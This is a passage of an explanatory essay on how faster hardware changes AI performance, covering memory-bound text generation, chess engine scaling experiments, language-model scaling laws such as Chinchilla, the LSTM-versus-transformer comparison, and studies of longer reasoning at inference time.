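Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Blackwell chips also support 4-bit formats. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit peak with a new chip's 4-bit peak therefore overstates the speedup for a program that uses only 16-bit numbers.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed, but FlashAttention-3 ran only about 1.6 times faster, reaching nearly 1,200 teraflops, partly because the exponentials get no faster. The switch also takes work, since the 8-bit instructions require a different arrangement of the data in memory.

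Fewer bits also mean more rounding, and a few unusually large values can make all the others less precise. Shah and colleagues dealt with this by giving each block of numbers its own scale and spreading out the large values, which made the error 2.6 times smaller than in a simpler 8-bit version. Using fewer bits still changes the calculation, so developers have to check that the program's answers are good enough.

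### Why memory speed limits text generation

The utilisation figures for attention describe one operation on one chip. A whole training run usually achieves a lower share of peak, because it also includes steps with little arithmetic and periods when chips wait for each other's results. Utilisation can be far lower still when a trained model writes text for a single user.

Suppose a model has 35 billion weights, the numbers it learned during training, and stores each in two bytes. The weights take up 70 of the roughly 80 gigabytes of main memory on an H100. To produce one token, the chip has to read every weight and do about two operations with it. Shah and colleagues report that this memory runs at 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. The 70 billion operations would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about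 0.3% of the time, and the user gets at most 48 tokens a second.

A chip with 100 times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would still take 21 milliseconds per token. Doubling the memory speed would halve that time, and so would storing each weight in one byte instead of two. The H100's shared memory is faster and can deliver 31 terabytes a second, but it holds only about 30 megabytes in total, which is too little to store the weights.

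Because a model writes its tokens in sequence, the chip has to read the weights again for each one. During training, the whole text is available from the start, and the chip can read a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. The same applies when a model reads a user's question, so arithmetic speed matters much more for both jobs.

A company serving many users can also have a chip read the weights once for many conversations at once. In this example, a chip handling about 300 conversations would spend as long on arithmetic as on reading weights. Throughput would be nearly 300 times as high as with one conversation, with little change in latency. Memory makes this hard in practice, because each conversation needs its own for the attention step and the weights leave only about ten gigabytes for all 300.

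Splitting the weights across eight chips would provide more memory and let the chips read eight portions at once. But the chips would have to exchange results many times for every token, so the wait would shrink by less than a factor of eight. An AI that thought token by token would face the same limits on a supercomputer. Its speedup would depend more on the new machine's memory and the connections between its chips than on a 200-fold increase in peak speed.

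## Chess and other search programs on faster computers

Chess programs that search until time runs out can play better on a faster machine without any change to their code. Tests with old and new programs give an idea of how much the extra speed helps.

### How a search program uses extra time

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes how every chess program looks ahead to positions that could arise and estimates how good each one is. The possible continuations form a tree, in which each legal move is a branch and each reply branches off from it. Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply.

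A program that looks two plies ahead works like this:

1. It lists its own legal moves and all the opponent's replies to each.
2. It scores every resulting position, for example by counting the pieces.
3. For each of its own moves, it assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply.
4. It plays the move that leaves it best off after that reply.

A chess program that searches one ply ahead scores taking a defended pawn with the queen as a good move, because it gains a pawn. A two-ply search scores the same move as bad, because it includes the opponent's reply, which takes the queen. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, but the deeper search finds the better move.

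A program that always stopped at two plies would gain only speed from a faster machine. Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm that looked two moves ahead, and working through it by hand took 15 to 30 minutes a move. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds a move, but it would choose the same moves. Later programs typically search one ply deep, then two, then three, and play the best move found when time runs out. A faster machine completes more of these rounds in the time allowed.

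Each round takes far more computation than the one before. If both players always had ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and six plies would mean a million. Chess positions usually offer more than ten moves, but programs can skip many that couldn't affect the choice. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a chess program needs about six times the speed to search one ply deeper. A machine 200 times as fast, as in the TaihuLight story, would therefore search only about three plies deeper, since 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

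### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

An Elo lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change these percentages. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that the system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Elo ratings would be meaningless in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where that assumption fails.

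### New software on old hardware

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on speed. It had 480 chips built only for chess and searched about 200 million positions a second. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) reports that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the machine ran at roughly a fifth of the chips' combined peak speed. Hsu thought a redesigned chip, searching about 30 million positions a second, might let a desktop computer beat the champion.

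Better software could have done it without the special chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum user hippke estimated how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the 2010s, would have played on older computers. The experiment imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could search, and ran 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of Stockfish 8 and against older programs, which helped calibrate the ratings. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each search limit to a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and to a year. The estimated error in computing power was about 20%, and certainly less than 50%.

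Stockfish 8 had a rating of roughly 3,400 at about 100,000 MIPS and 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. The Intel 486 chip in a good desktop computer of 1994 ran at 70 MIPS, so with Stockfish 8 an ordinary computer could apparently have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. This is a small, measurable case of hardware overhang. The post puts the largest gap between old and new software at 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

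The post also mistakenly states that Elo rises with roughly the square of compute, which would mean that ten times the compute turns a rating of 2,850 into about 285,000. Its graph plots Elo against compute on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke replaced the MIPS figures with Stockfish's measured speed on old chips. This moved the year when a home computer could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Home-computer programs of the time reached it only in about 2006, so the gap was still around ten years. The exact year is doubtful. By the post's figures, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 85,000 positions a move to play at Kasparov's level. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could do that in 14 seconds, much less time than tournament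 players have for a typical move.

The new measurements also showed that the graph isn't a straight line. Cutting the search from 17.5 million positions a move to 1.1 million, a sixteenth as many, lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 97 points. The next sixteenfold cut lowered it by 403 points, and the one after that by 899.

### Old software on new hardware

Running an old program on a new machine is a more useful way to learn what better hardware does for a finished program. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) set out to do this. In the first attempt, Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, played Stockfish overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much.

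An easier test compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor in 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Giving the old version eight times the computing power closed 189 of the 379 rating points between them, and it needed about 32 times the computing power to match the new one. The games allowed 30 seconds or less of thinking time, so the result may not hold for slower games.

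Rebel was then tested again on a rented server. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, it drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630, so Rebel's rating on the server was about 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in the 1990s.

Rebel therefore gained 274 Elo points from the server without any change to its code, enough that it would score about 83% against itself on the Pentium. But Stockfish 13 on the server was 1,215 points above Rebel on the Pentium, so the faster machine closed only 23% of that gap.

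The post gives Rebel's increase in computing power as about 200 times, from 90,000 positions a move to 17.5 million, but its own settings don't support this. A processor core searching 1.5 million positions a second, with about 2.1 seconds for each move, searches only about 3 million, which is 35 times as many as on the Pentium. Rebel's old rating also came from a Swedish list of the time, and any mismatch between that list and the modern scale would change the 274 points directly.

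Grace describes a similar change across a whole rating list. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by an average of 120 points.

### Hardware, software and the combination

New chess programs might be better on any machine, or only better at using fast ones. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that could distinguish these three causes.

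His design needs two matches. The first runs the old program on old hardware and measures how little computing power the new program needs to equal it. The second runs the new program on new hardware and measures how much the old program needs to catch up. If the new software is better by the same factor at every speed, the ratio of the old program's computing power to the new program's will be about the same in both matches. If the new software is mainly adapted to fast machines, the ratio will be much larger in the second match.

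The new version of Stockfish could match the old one with about 1/27 of the computing power, and the old one needed about 32 times as much to match the new one. These ratios are close, which suggests that most of the improvement over those eight years was general, although the first ratio comes from only ten games.

To cover a longer period, hippke proposed rating an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. The published figures allow a rough version of this test with Rebel 6 and Stockfish 8.

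| Program | Old machine (90,000 positions a move) | New machine (17.5 million positions a move) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | about 2,690 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 |

Faster hardware alone adds about 275 points, and new software alone adds about 455. These gains add up to 730 of the roughly 890 points gained in total. The other 160 points appear only when the new software runs on the new machine.

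Those 160 points may not be real, because Stockfish 8's rating on the old machine comes from games against faster copies of itself, and games within one family of programs exaggerate differences. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, but only 379 apart on a list that compares many programs. Correcting Stockfish 8's rating by the same proportion would raise it to about 3,040 on the old machine, and the extra 160 points would disappear. The doubt about how many positions Rebel searched also makes the 160-point figure less certain.

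Neural networks provide better evidence that some software is useful only on faster hardware. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a neural-network Go program. Even on one processor core and with almost no search, it reached a rating of about 2,300 on an online server, a level older programs couldn't match on large clusters. According to the commenter, the underlying methods were fairly old, and new hardware had made the networks practical to train. Such programs can also be difficult to run on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines may be unable to run its network at all.

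Hardware also helps programmers write better software. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, notes that faster machines let researchers try more ideas in the same time. Chess developers test a change to their code by playing thousands of quick games, so some of the progress attributed to software in these comparisons depended on fast computers.

Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of the improvement to hardware. They compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in their ratings. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points in chess and 246 in Go. But software also improved over those decades, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from better code. Tests that keep the program fixed avoid this problem.

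Grace studied logic puzzles, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning as well as chess and Go. The gains from software were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware would account for between half and two-thirds of the total. The estimates for chess were noisy but consistent with hardware contributing about half. Grace warns that fields with good records of progress may also have progressed unusually fast.

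The gains varied greatly even within one field. One of the logic puzzles was SAT, the problem that Kaye used in his Minesweeper proof. The recorded time to solve one SAT problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a far larger drop than two years of better hardware could explain. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 2001.

### Training and search in Hex

Jones studied programs that improve in two ways, by training for longer and by searching more during a game. The programs played Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each network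 fell short.

Between random and perfect play in Hex, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest number, because they hold two-thirds of all the numbers. Jones doesn't claim that Hex works this way. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

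Jones then took trained networks for the 9 × 9 board and varied only the number of positions they searched per move, from 1 to 512. This is similar to running a finished program on a faster computer. Searching more positions could make a network much stronger, but the gains followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off.

Training could replace search. With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, so one that had examined 60 positions a move could examine four instead. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. A finished program can automatically search more on a faster machine, but training a better network produces a different program, and somebody has to decide to do it.

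### Why returns shrink, and whether it matters

Extra search brings smaller and smaller gains for two reasons. Each additional ply multiplies the computation required, so steady progress in depth needs exponential growth in computing power. Each additional ply also improves play less. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against one another and found that searching one ply deeper added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, but fewer above that. A strong program has usually found a good move already, so looking deeper changes its choice less often, and a program that already played perfectly would gain nothing.

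Elo is a logarithmic scale, so it can make the returns look smaller than they are. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. If ten times the computing power always brought 242 points, the odds would rise roughly as compute to the power of 0.6, so returns would still diminish, but much less severely. At high speeds, however, Stockfish 8 gained little on either scale. Its last doubling of search added 14 points, enough for an expected score of only 52% against the slower version.

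Some critics of intelligence-explosion forecasts argue that AI as a whole will face similar limits. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that the difficulty of many problems grows much faster than their size. If designing a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could only design a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as those humans, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

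In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the AI could at least copy itself, producing another AI that is just as intelligent. He also argues that mathematical results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while a good approximation is often enough. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, although finding the shortest route is a classic hard problem. He adds that an AI could also acquire more hardware, and that a small advantage can have large consequences.

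He illustrates the last point with chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, compared with a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. Against Carlsen, Komodo's expected score would be 94% per game, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation treats every game as a win or a loss, although top players often draw. Even so, small advantages add up over a series of games.

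This reply shows that shrinking returns can still have large consequences, but not that they will. Komodo's advantage matters so much because it has an opponent and the winner takes the match. The Minesweeper solver PSEQ had no opponent, so its tiny gain from extra computing stayed tiny. Chess players also start with equal forces, which is rare in real conflicts. One reader of hippke's post suggested repeating the experiments with the stronger program missing some of its pieces, to measure how large a disadvantage extra computing power can overcome.

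## More computing power during training

Neural networks, such as KataGo or the language model behind a chatbot, owe most of their ability to training, the process that sets their weights before anyone uses them. A program that trains a language model works like this:

1. It fills the network's weights with random numbers.
2. It takes a batch of text and, at each position, uses the weights to give every possible next token a probability.
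3. It calculates the loss, which is higher the less probability the network gave to the tokens that actually came next.
4. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it.
5. It returns to step 2 with the next batch, until it has done the planned number of steps.

### The same job on a faster machine

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about three and a half days, and a machine a hundred times as fast in about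 50 minutes.

Both machines would produce the same model, apart from tiny rounding differences. The job's settings fix the number of weights, the text and the number of steps, regardless of the machine's speed. To get a better model, somebody has to increase at least one of the three. Brundage distinguishes an AI system's speed from the level it reaches, and notes that faster chips raised the level in deep learning by making larger networks and datasets practical.

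A programmer could instead tell the training program to run until a deadline, as a chess program does, so that a faster machine would complete more steps. But the number of weights would stay the same, and the nudges to the weights have to shrink on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that models were noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A programmer who uses a faster machine to run more steps therefore also has to change the schedule.

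Even finishing sooner has a limit. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so extra processors help mainly by sharing the work of a larger batch. Larger batches make each nudge more accurate, but with diminishing returns. For reaching any given loss, Kaplan and colleagues confirmed a trade-off between the number of steps, *S*, and the amount of data processed, *E*:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

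*S_min* is the smallest number of steps that could reach a given loss, and *E_min* is the smallest amount of data. A run that takes twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum data. Cutting the steps to 1.1 times the minimum raises the data to 11 times the minimum, so this run takes 45% fewer steps than the first but needs five and a half times as much calculation. As in Amdahl's law, some of the work has to happen in sequence however many processors there are.

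### The scaling law and a worked example

The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A network with a loss of 2.58 does about as well as guessing among 13 equally likely tokens, because e^2.58 is about 13.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

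L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- *L* is the loss at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of weights, which researchers usually call parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, assuming that the model sees each one once.
- *E*, which here no longer stands for data processed, is the loss of an ideal predictor. The fit puts it at 1.69. It is above zero because most text could continue in several plausible ways.
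- A/N^0.34, with *A* = 406.4, is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^0.28, with *B* = 410.7, is the extra loss due to limited training.

For the model above, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

The published constants are somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original graphs and refitted the formula. They traced the error to the original paper's rounding of an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and to a fitting program that stopped before it found the best constants. The new fit is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

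The table applies both sets of constants to a machine that can do 100 times the calculation in the time allowed.

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same job, finished sooner) | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| All on a larger model | 100 billion | 20 billion | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| All on more data | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2.19 | 2.24 |
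| Split equally | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Splitting a 100-fold increase in compute equally means using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. With either set of constants, the best possible split would lower the loss by less than 0.01 more. With the 2022 constants, the loss above the floor of 1.69 falls from 0.89 to 0.44, so 100 times the compute removes about half of it. Another factor of 100 would remove about half of the remainder.

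The two middle rows are less certain, because a 100-billion-parameter model and a two-trillion-token dataset are both outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate to larger training runs.

### Dividing compute between size and data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both model size and data by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the model, for runs of every length. This made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

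They tested their advice against Gopher, their company DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula gives a difference in loss of only 0.03 to 0.06 between the two models, depending on the constants, so a small drop in loss can accompany a clear gain on tests. The gain was uneven across subjects. Chinchilla scored 67% in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49%, but only 32% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37%. The lower mathematics score may partly be chance, since a single subject has few questions.

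Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb, but the best ratio depends on the training text and the type of model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a public web dataset and found that the best size for Gopher's computing budget was 70 billion parameters, whereas the 2022 constants give 40 billion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. For a given budget, these models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule gives, and a correspondingly smaller model.

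The rule also leaves out the cost of running the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. In the table, the model that got all the extra data has a slightly higher loss (by 0.06 or 0.11) than the model with an equal split. But it has a tenth as many parameters, so it needs about a tenth of the computation to generate each token, and a company with many users might well prefer it.

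### LSTMs and transformers

The constants in a scaling law are specific to one type of network, and some types improve more than others from the same increase in compute. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, use attention to compare each token directly with earlier ones.

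Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they fell behind further into the passage, where there was more earlier text to draw on. This comparison held the number of parameters equal rather than the compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how the loss of LSTMs and transformers falls with compute. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to compute to the power of −0.093, and the LSTM's in proportion to compute to the power of −0.067. By those exponents,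 100 times the compute removes 35% of the transformer's loss above the floor but only 27% of the LSTM's.

The gap in compute therefore widens as the target gets harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The newer Stockfish kept about the same lead over the older one at low and high computing power, whereas much of the transformer's advantage appears only with a lot of compute.

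Most other improvements in the experiment were small and did not grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a transformer with older versions, its exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. The gains also overlapped. The separately measured improvements over the LSTM multiply to a factor of 21.7, but together they gave 7.9.

The study then extrapolates to the training budgets of 2023, around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the improvements since 2012 make each FLOP 3,360 times as effective. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the switch to Chinchilla's balance of size and data for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

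The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain because the 2023 budgets are tens of thousands of times larger than the biggest run in the experiment. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The widening from 7.9 to 29 is firmer evidence because it comes from actual runs.

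Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of software progress depends on the program chosen for comparison. They consider a series of ever larger transformers in which the compute grows but the software stays the same. All use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement by that measure is zero.

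### Sutton and Hooker on why methods win

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods win because they can use the extra computing power that keeps becoming available. Researchers typically plan a project as if their computers will never get faster. If that were true, the best way to improve a program would be to build in human knowledge, such as rules about good chess positions. This knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off. As much faster machines become available over the following years, a simpler method that can use them for search or learning overtakes the program built on expert rules. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

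*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the chips and programming tools of its time, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the parts of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept them. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications the networks need. Graphics chips, designed for video games and film animation, happened to be good at them. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

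That comparison fits both explanations. The networks needed a great deal of calculation before they worked well, as Sutton would expect, but four suitable chips did the work of thousands of unsuitable cores, which fits Hooker's account. On Sutton's account, any large increase in affordable computing would eventually have favoured learning and search over built-in knowledge, whereas on Hooker's, a different approach might have won if the chips had been different.

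Nobody can rerun the history of AI research on different hardware, and even a partial test is expensive. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 to $80 million and takes two to three years. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, are one piece of evidence for the hardware lottery. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the graphics chips and AI chips that most researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run.

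The comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives Sutton some support. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so the transformer's advantage in their experiment cannot come simply from running faster on graphics chips. Hooker could answer that transformers attracted years of tuning because they ran well on those chips. A researcher without the right hardware might also abandon an idea that needs scale because it looks mediocre in a small test.

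Sutton seems right about the broad direction, since search and learning have kept improving as computers became more powerful. Hooker better explains the timing, and why one learning method succeeded before another. On either account, people had to change the software before it could use the new hardware.

### Extra compute without new data

Some critics of intelligence-explosion forecasts argue that AI will run out of text, after which more computing power would only produce today's models faster. Under Chinchilla's rule, a training run with 200 times the compute, which matches the TaihuLight machine's advantage, needs about 14 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla used.

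The objection is too strong if read literally, because a larger model learns more from the same text. In the worked example, using all the extra compute to train a larger model on the same data still lowered the loss from 2.58 to 2.30. But with only 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.23 by the 2022 constants, or 2.17 by the newer ones. The equal-split model gets below both figures with ten billion parameters because it trains on ten times as much text.

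The formula assumes that the model sees each token once, but developers can also train on the same text repeatedly. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard training run, a model processed about 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 23 billion, or nearly six passes. They saw no overfitting, except possibly in the largest models. An overfitted model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Chinchilla's training included about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. Some repetition is evidently harmless, but a sixth pass may be less useful than the first. When Kaplan and colleagues cut the dataset to about 20 million tokens, overfitting began very early, and no increase in model size could make up for the missing text.

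Better training text can partly make up for having less of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison by Li and colleagues (2024), who claimed that their filtered web dataset made training ten times as efficient. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Such filtering would let a developer get more from a fixed budget, but it discards text, so it helps less when a developer already has more compute than text. Datasets are also hard to compare because each has its own scale of loss.

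A program can use compute to generate new training examples, called synthetic data. Jones's Hex networks learned this way, and data was never the limit because the rules of Hex determine who has won every game. A language model can also write any amount of text, but for most of it no rule determines whether it is true. A model trained on its own unchecked statements could simply repeat its mistakes.

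Mathematics and programming are closer to Hex, since software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a problem many times and uses these checks to adjust its weights in favour of the successful attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the change from conventional language models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as ten times the compute in the original training. Training doesn't account for all of that gain, because reasoning models also do much more calculation for each answer.

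The objection therefore fails for tasks where a computer can generate problems and check the solutions, but it is much stronger for questions about the physical world. If nobody has measured how a new drug affects patients, a larger training run can improve the model's guess, but checking that guess still requires a clinical trial.

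## More computing power while a trained model answers

After training, a language model's weights stay fixed, so a faster chip generally makes its answers arrive sooner but doesn't make them better. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 40 seconds to write a 2,000-token answer. A chip ten times as fast, in both memory speed and arithmetic, would cut that to 4 seconds. The wording might change, because models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they calculate, but it might also change between two runs on the old chip.

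The model does not use the other 36 seconds. A chess program can search until its time runs out, but a language model stops when it produces a token that marks the end of its answer or reaches a limit set by a developer. To use more time, somebody has to raise the limit or write software that gives the model more to do. "Inference-time compute" is researchers' term for the calculation a trained model does while answering. The main ways to use more of it are to let the model reason for longer, run it several times on the same question, and let it use tools over many steps.

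### Longer reasoning

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so in a single run it can do more calculation before answering only by writing more tokens first. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2,000 times as much calculation as writing one. The model can also use the intermediate results it has written. Longer reasoning means a longer wait unless each token is generated faster, but separate attempts at a question can run at the same time on more chips.

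In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the value of longer reasoning on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying design but answers directly. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

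On the easiest puzzles, the models did at least as well without reasoning. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's score fell to about zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure they also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. A higher limit would probably not have helped those models.

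Lawsen (2025) disputed the paper that same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the tests. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes cut their lists of moves short, with a note that this was to avoid a long answer. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens, at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move.

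Lawsen was right about the flaw in River Crossing, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, also notes. Shojaee and colleagues removed the affected puzzles from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But the length of the answers doesn't explain the remaining failures. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40. If they had stopped early to save space, their lists would have been incomplete, but these lists contained mistakes. Giving the models the correct procedure hardly helped. They could apparently describe the method, and even program it, but not carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps.

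Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that opened with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asked for the number of fruits. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% with little or no reasoning but 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question five times and ranked its answers by length. When the questions contained five distracting statements, the shortest answers were right 70% of the time and the longest 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less with reasoning length.

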